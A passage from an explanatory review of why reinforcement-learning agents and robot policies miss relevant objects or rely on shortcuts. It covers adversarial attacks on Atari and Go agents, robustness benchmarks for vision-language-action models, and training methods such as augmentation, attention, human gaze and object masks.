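- **Excessive invariance:** the right answer changes, o(x*) ≠ o(x), but the network's answer stays the same, D(x*) = D(x).

To demonstrate excessive invariance, the researchers built a classifier that can run backwards. It divides the information in a photograph into the logits, which determine the label, and everything else. They combined the logits from one photograph with the remaining information from another and ran the network backwards to produce a picture. It looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for 1,000 categories as it gave the first. They got similar results with an ordinary classifier by adjusting the picture step by step.

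Jacobsen and colleagues identify the training objective as a major cause. It trains a network to predict the label, but not to use everything in the picture that is relevant to the label. Training agents on reward has the same limitation.

For an agent, the right answer is the best action instead of a label. Several failures in games then fit one error or the other:

| Change | Should the agent's play change? | What happened | Error |
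|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout's bricks change colour | No | Some agents lost nearly all their score | Excessive sensitivity |
| One Amidar segment is already covered | Hardly | In one example, reward fell to about a tenth | Excessive sensitivity |
| CoinRun's coin moves | Yes | Agents often ran past it | Excessive invariance |
| Pong's opponent freezes | Hardly | Most agents lost heavily | Excessive sensitivity to the paddle, probably with too little to the ball |

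A missed-object failure is a case of excessive invariance, and a shortcut can involve both excessive invariance and excessive sensitivity. A decision failure need not involve either error, because an agent can react to the right objects and still choose badly.

### Small changes that defeat Atari agents

Early research on attacks focused on excessive sensitivity. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained agents on four Atari games with DQN and two algorithms that learn a policy directly. They then made small changes to the input images, calculated to make the agents play worse.

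In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut an agent's score by half or more. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so saving the altered picture would have erased the changes. The DQN agents were generally the most vulnerable. Changes calculated for one agent often lowered the scores of others too, even those trained with a different algorithm, though by less.

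In one Pong example, a different kind of alteration created a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. The agent had chosen a good action before the alteration, so the failure shows that the network was too easily misled rather than that it had never learned to detect the ball.

These are worst-case results. Random flicker on a screen is very unlikely to match a pattern calculated to fool a particular network, so they are weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary play.

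### Why resisting small changes may not help

The usual defence is adversarial training, which includes harmful changes in the training data. For a classifier f, the aim is to reduce the robust error:

robust error = E[max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + Δ) ≠ y}]

Here Δ is the change to picture x, ε is the largest allowed size of that change, y is the original label, and 1{…} is 1 if the network gets the label wrong and 0 otherwise. The network should give the same answer for every picture within distance ε of the original.

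That is a mistake if a small change can remove something important. Take an 84 by 84 picture in which the ball covers four pixels and differs from the background by 0.6 in brightness. One common measure of size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes:

- Erasing the ball gives √(4 × 0.6²) = 1.2.
- Brightening the whole picture by about 0.014 gives √(7,056 × 0.014²) ≈ 1.2.

The first change removes the most important object in the game, but a person would barely notice the second. A network trained to ignore every change up to size 1.2 must ignore both.

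When each pixel can change by at most 0.01, no allowed change can erase the ball, so the training doesn't teach the network to ignore it. But the training doesn't teach the network to notice the ball either, because a policy that always moves left also resists every possible change to the picture.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered pictures of handwritten digits so that people saw a different digit, while changing each pixel by no more than 0.4. One network was mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate under any change within that limit. On 50 pictures altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The guarantee was correct, but it assumed that the original label still applied.

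They also altered pictures automatically and kept those that people now labelled differently. An undefended network agreed with people on 51% of these pictures, compared with 8% to 27% for five defended networks. Training on more varied pictures, with digits rotated and shifted, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

A change of 0.4 is very large, and digits are much simpler than games. But networks trained to resist changes below 0.1 also became more vulnerable to this kind of alteration. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the conflict will arise in any set of images with small objects, because a small change can hide one. Atari images contain small objects, but the study did not test agents.

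Tests on Atari agents have found another drawback of adversarial training. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested agents on simple changes to the picture, such as blurring, rotating or shifting it, which required no knowledge of the agent. Shifting the Pong picture by two pixels along one axis and one along the other made an ordinary agent lose every point. Agents with adversarial training were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to several such changes. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) also found that adversarial training made Atari agents more sensitive to changes that vary gradually across the picture.

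Those agents had become less sensitive to one kind of change but too sensitive to another, so resistance to one kind of change doesn't guarantee robustness in general. The results don't show that adversarial training made the agents overlook objects.

### Ring-shaped groups in Go

In the board game Go, an agent far stronger than any person makes mistakes that a beginner could avoid. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by filling every empty point next to it.

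KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search procedure uses the network to choose which possible continuations to examine and to evaluate them. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary by having it play against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its internal weights. A first version won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, which a simple rule prevented. The second won by capturing a large group that formed a ring:

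| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary plays like a novice, and amateurs can beat it.

In a typical game, the adversary sacrifices a small group, and KataGo surrounds it with a chain of stones that eventually forms a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game and often detects its mistake only one move before the capture. In the game that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail, KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189. They think someone with only a few months' experience might have found the right move.

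Other Go programs share the weakness. The same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs, without any training against them. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot over 90% of the time without computer help.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that such programs struggle to judge ring-shaped groups, which are normally very rare. If rarity were the whole problem, practice with rings should solve it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this and two other defences:

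1. **Practice positions.** Wu had already begun starting a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings.
2. **Repeated attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.
3. **A different network.** Wu had also proposed that KataGo's convolutional network learned a local method of judging groups that fails for large ones. The researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly.

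Each of the first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training. The researchers then trained new adversaries against all three programs:

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, network of December 2023 | Trick involving the rule against repeated positions | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, network of May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
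| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring around small groups on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. The original adversary won 82% of games against an undefended KataGo with 1 million visits, compared with 56% and 42% here against defenders with much less search. The attack that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But most new attacks took a small fraction of the computation used to train the defender, and none of the defences met the researchers' standard of avoiding game-losing blunders that a human would not make.

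The transformer also lost, so convolution cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that practises only against a copy of itself may never meet an opponent that exposes a mistake they share. The rarity of rings in training does not fully explain the losses, since 18% of the practice games in the nine-round defence were against an adversary that used them, and the final program still lost to new variations. People find the differences between these rings minor, but what the network learned from one did not reliably carry over to another.

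### Perception or search?

KataGo receives the exact position of every stone, so a blurred or small picture can't cause it to miss a ring. It could still fail to recognise the shape the stones form. Tseng and colleagues favour this explanation, and describe the programs as failing to represent a shape that amateurs easily learn.

KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning partly support them. As the adversary closes in, KataGo goes from winning to losing while its estimate stays near 99%. This is excessive invariance, meaning that the output barely changes in response to a change that reverses the result.

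However, Wang and colleagues found that the network does respond to rings. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and open in the other. The network's activity differed strongly in a few channels of one layer, and training against rings changed the same channels in a similar way. This suggests that the network detected something about the ring but evaluated it incorrectly, though the comparison doesn't show what those channels represent.

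More search corrects some of KataGo's mistakes, but not all of them. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion. The search depends on the network to select and evaluate continuations, so if the network's errors are large enough, even a huge search can settle on a losing move.

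The failure therefore seems to start in the network's evaluation, and search can only sometimes correct it. If perception includes recognising that a group is in danger, this is closer to a perception failure than to a lack of planning. A useful test would be to label the ring and its remaining empty points in the network's input. If KataGo then saved the group, the problem would probably be recognition.

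### Robots under changed conditions

Vision-language-action models are neural networks that control a robot's movements using camera images and a written instruction. Most of the evidence on their robustness comes from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. It varies the camera position, lighting, background, image noise, instruction wording, object layout and robot's starting position.

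Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, trained a model called DILL to separate what matters for a task from its visual setting. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) introduced MCF-Proto, which expresses movements relative to what the robot observes instead of in fixed room coordinates. The table compares them with two earlier models, by percentage of tasks completed:

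| Model | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 15.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, without wrist camera | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, with wrist camera | 56.4 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 75.8 |
| DILL, without wrist camera | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 68.7 |
| MCF-Proto | 69.7 | 98.3 | 93.3 | 84.0 |

The models differ in their training data and inputs, so small gaps between their results mean little. OpenVLA-OFT still shows the pattern clearly. Without a wrist camera, it completed 95.3% of the original tasks and coped well with new backgrounds, but it nearly always failed when the main camera moved.

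Newer models have the same uneven results. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), changes in lighting, background and noise each lowered a model's success rate by less than 2 percentage points, but camera changes reduced it to 9.8%. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) completed 87.8% of tasks overall, but only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with rearranged objects. The overall score doesn't show these weaknesses, and the score for one kind of change is still an average, so it doesn't show the worst case either.

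When a robot's camera moves, the same cup appears in a different part of the picture, although the arm should still reach to the same place. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* gives this changed relation between picture and movement as the reason such shifts are hard. A robot might detect the cup and still fail, because it reaches for where the cup would have been under the old view.

Training with other camera views helps a model handle changes in view. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a model trained only with the normal camera position succeeded in 16.8% of tasks with changed views. Training on pairs of pictures showing the same moment from different views raised this to 79.8%, and also requiring consistent actions across each pair raised it to 87.2%. Because this training included altered camera views, the test was easier than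 one in which the model has never trained with them.

### How far the game results extend

Robots can make the same two errors, and they can also learn shortcuts. Kim and colleagues trained a model on one group of tasks seen only from the left and another seen only from the right, then swapped the views. Their baseline model never completed the task it was told to do, and in 73% of attempts it carried out a task from the group it had seen from that side in training. Like the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, it kept its skills but used them for the wrong purpose. DILL completed the right task 58% of the time and made this substitution in only 5% of attempts. In a similar test on a physical robot, the baseline again substituted tasks and DILL never did.

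The failure rates from games do not apply to robots controlled by vision-language-action models. These models start with visual knowledge from pretraining and usually learn by copying demonstrations, while the Atari agents learned from pixels and reward alone. The Go results come from games against opponents trained to find weaknesses, so they don't indicate how often a robot would fail in an ordinary kitchen. The LIBERO-Plus success rates don't show whether a failure came from a missed object or a poor decision, because they don't measure what the model's output depends on.

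Making robots more robust can also lower their performance on the original tasks. DILL's success rate fell by an average of only 12.5 points across the four visual changes, compared with 37.6 for OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera, but DILL completed just 81.6% of the original tasks. Kim and colleagues caution that a background pattern may be irrelevant in one setting and part of the task in another. A model trained too strongly to ignore such details could lose information it needs.

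## Methods that direct agents to relevant objects

Researchers can try to direct an agent to relevant objects by altering its training images, limiting what the network passes on to its later layers, or training it to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. They can also penalise it for ignoring what people look at, or give it objects instead of raw pixels. Most tests of these methods measure the agent's return in a changed environment, which doesn't show directly whether it misses fewer objects.

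### Altering the training pictures

Data augmentation changes the training pictures in ways that shouldn't affect the agent's decisions. Unlike adding training levels, it needs no new gameplay. Three kinds are common:

- A random crop cuts out a slightly different part of the picture each time, so objects shift by a few pixels.
- Random convolution passes the picture through a filter with random weights, which changes colours and textures but keeps the overall shapes.
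- Random overlay blends the picture with an unrelated photograph.

The network trains on the altered pictures as if they were equivalent to the originals, so it learns to ignore the kind of difference the alteration introduces. This training does not cover other kinds of difference.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, tested how specific this benefit is. They used two existing methods. SODA trains the network on altered pictures separately from the policy, and SVEA uses altered pictures for the value estimates but not for the targets those estimates move towards. The agents learned five simulated physical tasks, such as walking or balancing a pole, each in one fixed setting. The researchers then changed the colours or put a video in the background. These are the average returns over the five tasks,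 out of a maximum of 1,000:

| Method and training alteration | New colours | Video background |
|---|---|---|
| SODA, random convolution | 848 | 583 |
| SODA, random overlay | 826 | 810 |
| SVEA, random convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA, random overlay | 889 | 848 |

Agents trained with overlays coped much better with video backgrounds than agents trained with random convolution. Wang and colleagues describe an opposite bias, in favour of random convolution, when colours change. But that advantage was only slight, perhaps because blending a photograph into the image also changes its colours.

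Mixing the two alterations often helps. In Finger Spin, where a simulated finger has to keep an object turning, SVEA's score against the most distracting videos rose from 335 with overlays alone to 650 when each batch of training pictures got one of the two alterations at random.

None of these alterations would remove the shortcut in Pong. The opponent's paddle stays level with the ball however much the colours change, so the agent gains nothing by tracking the ball instead. A crop may also cut off an important object at the edge of the screen, and random colours may make a ball blend into the background. Training on such pictures can cause excessive invariance.

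### Attention inside the network

Other researchers built the selection of relevant regions into the network itself. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019), Mott and colleagues gave Atari agents an attention mechanism based on queries:

1. A convolutional network turns the screen into a grid. Each location i has a key kᵢ, which the network uses for matching, and a value vᵢ, which holds the information to pass on.
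2. A second network, which has a memory of earlier steps, produces a query q.
3. The agent compares the query with every key and turns the results into weights that add up to 1.
4. It adds up the values according to those weights and bases its action on the total.

In symbols, with softmax producing the weights:

answer = Σ softmax(q · kᵢ) vᵢ

If three locations match the query with scores of 3, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so most of the information comes from the first location. Because the query depends on memory, the agent can look for different things at different moments, somewhat as people do. The agents scored competitively with strong agents of the time, and the researchers could use the weights as a map of attention without any blurring.

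However, the agent learns its queries from reward, so it has no more incentive than other agents to look for an object that never affected its reward.

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) imposed a stricter limit in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*. Their AttentionAgent divides the picture into a few hundred overlapping patches and calculates

A = softmax((X W_k)(X W_q)ᵀ / √d)

X has one row of pixel values per patch, W_k and W_q are learned, and d is a fixed scaling number. The patch weights in each row of A sum to 1. The agent adds up each column of A to get the importance of one patch, then keeps the ten most important patches. A small controller receives only the positions of those ten, not their contents. Choosing the top ten provides no useful gradient, so the researchers trained the agent by random variation and selection.

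In a car-racing game, AttentionAgent still drove well after the researchers changed the colours of the road and grass or added bars at the sides of the screen. It failed when they replaced the grass with frames from videos. When they replaced the grass with random noise, it picked patches of noise instead of road. An agent trained from scratch on the noisy version drove only moderately well and also attended to the noise. Limiting how much an agent can attend to evidently doesn't ensure that it attends to the right things.

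### Learning which features matter

Bertoin and colleagues (2022) used an agent's own saliency map as a training signal in *Look where you look!* Their method, the saliency-guided Q-network or SGQN, has three steps:

1. Use gradients to find the pixels that most affect the agent's value estimate, and keep the top few per cent as a mask.
2. Train the network to give about the same estimate when it receives only the pixels inside the mask.
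3. Train it to predict the mask from altered versions of the picture, so that it picks out the same regions when the background changes.

*DeGuV* (Pham, Chi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the results are sensitive to the share of pixels that the mask keeps, usually 2% to 5%, or about 140 to 350 pixels in an 84 by 84 picture. A bigger concern for missed objects is that the mask comes from the network. If the network's value estimate hardly depends on an enemy, the enemy will probably fall outside the mask, and the second step then trains the network to do without it.

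Pham and colleagues get their mask from a depth camera instead. One network turns the depth picture into a mask, and the agent multiplies its colour picture by that mask, which can set irrelevant pixels to zero. New colours don't change how far away things are, so the mask stays stable when the researchers augment the training data by altering the colour picture. A stable mask is useful because augmentation makes the data more varied, which can slow learning and make it unstable. The researchers report better results than earlier methods on simulated robot-arm tasks, and they ran the trained policy on a real arm with no further training. However, a mask based on depth can't single out a flat mark on a table, because the mark is at the same distance as the table around it.

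Wang and colleagues' method, Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling or T2RD, tries to separate relevant from irrelevant information within the network. An encoder turns the picture at time t into a list of numbers zₜ. The network divides this information into μₜ, which should hold what matters for the task, and εₜ, which should hold the rest, such as colours and background. Only μₜ goes to the policy. A prime marks the versions that come from an altered picture, and training minimises three losses:

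L₁ = ‖μ′ₜ − μₜ‖²

L₂ = ‖zₜ − d(μ′ₜ, εₜ)‖²

L₃ = ‖P(μ′ₜ, aₜ) − μₜ₊₁‖²

- The consistency loss L₁ makes μ the same for the original and altered pictures.
- The reconstruction loss L₂ requires another network, d, to rebuild zₜ from the altered picture's μ′ₜ and the original's εₜ. If μ′ₜ still contains the altered colours, they conflict with εₜ and the loss goes up. It also discourages the network from throwing information away.
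- The prediction loss L₃ requires a third network, P, to predict the next μ from the current one and the agent's action aₜ.

The researchers add L₃ because the first two losses separate appearance from content but don't ensure that the content is relevant. Their example is the agent's shadow, which may count as content although it doesn't matter for control. L₃ probably wouldn't remove the shadow, because a shadow moves with the body and is just as predictable. The loss could also make the network less likely to represent something important but hard to predict, such as an enemy that enters from outside the screen. None of the five simulated tasks contains an enemy, so the experiments don't test this.

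These are the average returns over the five tasks. DrQ is an older method that averages its estimates over several altered versions of each picture:

| Method | New colours | Easier videos | Harder videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 603 | 578 | 129 |
| SVEA | 889 | 848 | 470 |
| SGQN | 845 | 897 | 748 |
| T2RD | 924 | 900 | 703 |

T2RD did best of the ten methods in 9 of the 15 combinations of task and test. On average, though, it only matched SGQN on the easier videos and did worse on the harder ones, mainly because SGQN was much better at walking (739 against 444).

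Much of T2RD's success also comes from combining two augmentations. In Finger Spin with the harder videos, it scored 227 with random convolution alone, 464 with overlays alone and 833 with both. SVEA scored 650 with the same mixture, so T2RD's three losses appear to help, but by less than a comparison with the ordinary version of SVEA would suggest.

In a simulated task where a robot arm puts a peg into a box, T2RD averaged 157 over four changed settings, compared with 100 for the next best method. Removing one of its three losses lowered the average to between 120 and 146. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the contribution of each loss is uncertain.

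Like DILL, T2RD could discard details that are relevant to the task. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to navigate by the texture of the ground.

### Human gaze as a training signal

A network can also learn from people which parts of the screen matter. In *AGIL* (2018), Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained one network to predict where Atari players look and another to predict their next action. The second network received both the ordinary picture and a copy that was dimmed except where the first network predicted players would look. With this extra input, it predicted players' actions more accurately and played better. Objects outside the predicted gaze area could still affect its decisions because they remained visible in the ordinary picture.

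Unlike methods that need a gaze prediction every time the agent acts, *GABRIL* (2025) uses gaze only during training, to reduce causal confusion in agents that copy an expert. It adds a penalty that encourages the network's internal activity to concentrate where the expert looked. The paper reports that GABRIL's improvement over plain copying was about 179% larger than that of other methods in Atari games and 76% larger in a driving simulator.

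The form of the penalty matters because gaze records only overt attention. Let Q be how strongly a person looked at a region and P how strongly the agent attends to it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. (Here the maps don't have to add up to 1.) Two possible penalties are:

two-sided penalty = Σ (Q − P)²

neglect-only penalty = Σ max(0, Q − P)²

Suppose someone playing Ms. Pac-Man looks at the path ahead and follows a ghost from the corner of their eye:

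| | Path | Ghost | Two-sided penalty | Neglect-only penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gaze | 1 | 0 | | |
| Agent A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Agent B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The two-sided penalty is the same for both agents, although agent A attends to everything that matters. Training agent A further with this penalty would push it to ignore the ghost and could create a missed-object failure. The neglect-only penalty leaves agent A unchanged and corrects agent B. Guo and colleagues added KL divergence to their comparison of maps for the same reason.

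In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained agents to copy human moves and penalized the network when its activity was low where the person had looked. They did not penalize activity where the person had not looked. The penalty improved the agents' performance by an average of 95% across 20 Atari games.

Penalizing an agent only for ignoring what people look at doesn't stop it from using a shortcut, because it can avoid the penalty by attending to everything. In the driving example, such a penalty could make the network attend to the pedestrian without making it ignore the dashboard light. To discourage attention to the light, researchers need more evidence that it is irrelevant than the driver not looking at it. They could get better evidence by switching the light on and off and checking whether the right action changes.

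Human guidance does not guarantee better results either. Wang and colleagues compared T2RD, which uses no human guidance, with Visarl, which trains agents with saliency maps made by people. Visarl had the best score at balancing a pole with new colours, 870 against 857 for T2RD. But T2RD did better on the other three tasks with reported results for new colours, and on all four with reported results for the easier videos.

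### Masks that show only objects

Object-centric agents receive objects instead of a full picture. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, introduced a simple way to do this called OCCAM. A detector draws a box around each object, the software blanks out everything else, and an ordinary convolutional network learns from the last four masked pictures. The researchers compared four kinds of mask:

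- Object masks keep each object's appearance.
- Binary masks replace every object with a white rectangle.
- Class masks give all objects of the same type the same colour.
- Planes put each type of object in a separate picture.

Another agent learned from a list of the objects' positions and other properties, with no picture. All the agents trained on the original games with PPO. The object information came from OCAtari, a tool that extracts objects from Atari games.

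In Pong, every agent won 21–0 in the original game. The researchers then tested them with the opponent frozen after each return, and with the opponent invisible but still playing:

| Input | Frozen opponent | Invisible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | −4.4 | Not reported |
| Object masks | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Binary masks | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Class masks | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| Planes | 12.4 | 21.0 |
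| List of objects | −21.0 | −20.9 |

The agent with the list lost every point against the frozen opponent, even though it received the ball's position directly and didn't have to find it in an image. Its decisions may still not have depended on the ball, because a network can ignore a number in a list just as it can ignore pixels.

Blüml and colleagues suggest that the masks helped because convolutional networks favour relations between nearby things. The ball touches the agent's paddle when the agent hits it, whereas the opponent is on the other side of the screen. A list doesn't mark the ball as closer. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it separately, and the agents with ordinary pictures also had a convolutional network and still did badly.

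Removing the background can also remove something the agent needs. In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river and must not hit the banks. The masks hide the banks, yet agents with masks scored about 8,000 in the original game, much the same as agents with ordinary pictures. The river always follows the same course, so the masked agents could learn where to fly without seeing it. The masks had still caused a missed-object failure, which appeared when the researchers changed the course. The masked agents' scores fell by 63% to 67%, compared with 15% for the agent with ordinary pictures.

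The results were more favourable in Ms. Pac-Man. Its walls are part of the background, but agents with masks scored between 4,549 and 7,188, compared with 3,174 for agents with ordinary pictures. The researchers didn't report testing these agents in a different maze, so the agents may have memorised the walls too.

### Agents that a person can inspect and correct

Delfosse and colleagues used Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), whose decisions are readable, to find the shortcut in Pong. A small neural network first learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from the relations between objects. The researchers then convert the network into a decision tree.

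A person can read the tree and remove an object, a property, a relation or an action before retraining the agent. In Pong, for example, they can stop the agent from calculating the vertical distance between the two paddles, so it has to find another way to position its own. With a saliency map, a person might notice that the opponent affects the output but would have no comparable way to remove that cue.

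People can also add a reward based on the relations:

extra reward = Σ α_g g

Here g is the value of a relation and α_g is a weight that the person chooses. If the weight on the vertical distance between the paddle and the ball is −0.01, the agent loses 0.3 points when the two are 30 pixels apart and 0.05 when they are 5 pixels apart. This rewards the agent for following the ball even before it has learned to win rallies.

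Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots on nine Atari games, and they scored about as well as deep agents that used ordinary images, or better. In Kangaroo, agents with human guidance achieved a level-completion score of 100%, so the guidance evidently kept them from standing still and punching monkeys.

The method depends on someone recognising which cue is wrong, which is easy in Pong but could be hard in a game with dozens of objects and hundreds of relations. OCAtari also supplied the objects to the agents in these tests, so they didn't have to learn to find them. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) combined SCoBots with an object extractor that learns without labelled examples, a step towards agents that find objects themselves.

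### Results on altered Atari games

HackAtari tests agents more broadly, using changes that mostly shouldn't make a game harder for people. In the main comparison of *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues made one change to each of 15 games, and people's scores clearly rose in 13. Object-centric agents lost little performance when only the colours changed, but many lost a lot when the gameplay changed.

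SCoBots did best among the object-centric agents, losing less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Unlike agents with a plain list of objects, they use ready-made relations and choose actions with a decision tree. The study didn't test these features separately, so it is unclear which helped.

The next table gives scores before and after some of the changes. IMPALA receives ordinary pictures, as does the first PPO agent:

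| Change | IMPALA | PPO, ordinary pictures | PPO, object masks | PPO, binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player turns red | 94 → −3 | 99 → −1 | 94 → 80 | 96 → 96 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 303 → 76 | 391 → 4 | 216 → 99 | 259 → 256 |
| Freeway: all cars turn black | 33 → 28 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 23 | 33 → 33 |
| Boxing: boxers swap places | 94 → 94 | 99 → 57 | 94 → −53 | 96 → −65 |
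| Freeway: all cars stop | 33 → 35 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks line up and stop moving | 281 → 0 | 301 → 9 | 278 → 11 | 290 → 4 |

The mask agents trained for 40 million frames and the others for 200 million, so the drops in score are more informative than the scores. Binary masks contain no colour, so recolouring does not affect them as long as the detector still finds the objects. Object masks keep the colours, and agents that used them lost more than half their score in Breakout.

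The masks didn't help with the gameplay changes. In Freeway, the cars were visible as rectangles, but the agents never got across the road when the cars stood still. Perhaps they had learned to wait for a car to pass. In Boxing, binary masks make the two boxers look alike, so an agent may have trouble telling which one it controls after they swap places. But agents given object masks, which keep the boxers' colours, failed as well.

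The Boxing results suggest that difficulty in picking out objects isn't the only cause of these failures. Agents with binary masks coped with the new colour but lost badly after the swap changed the layout. IMPALA, which doesn't use masks, did the reverse, so an agent can cope with some gameplay changes without them. Better perception can prevent some failures, but agents must also learn to use what they perceive in ways that still work when the game changes.
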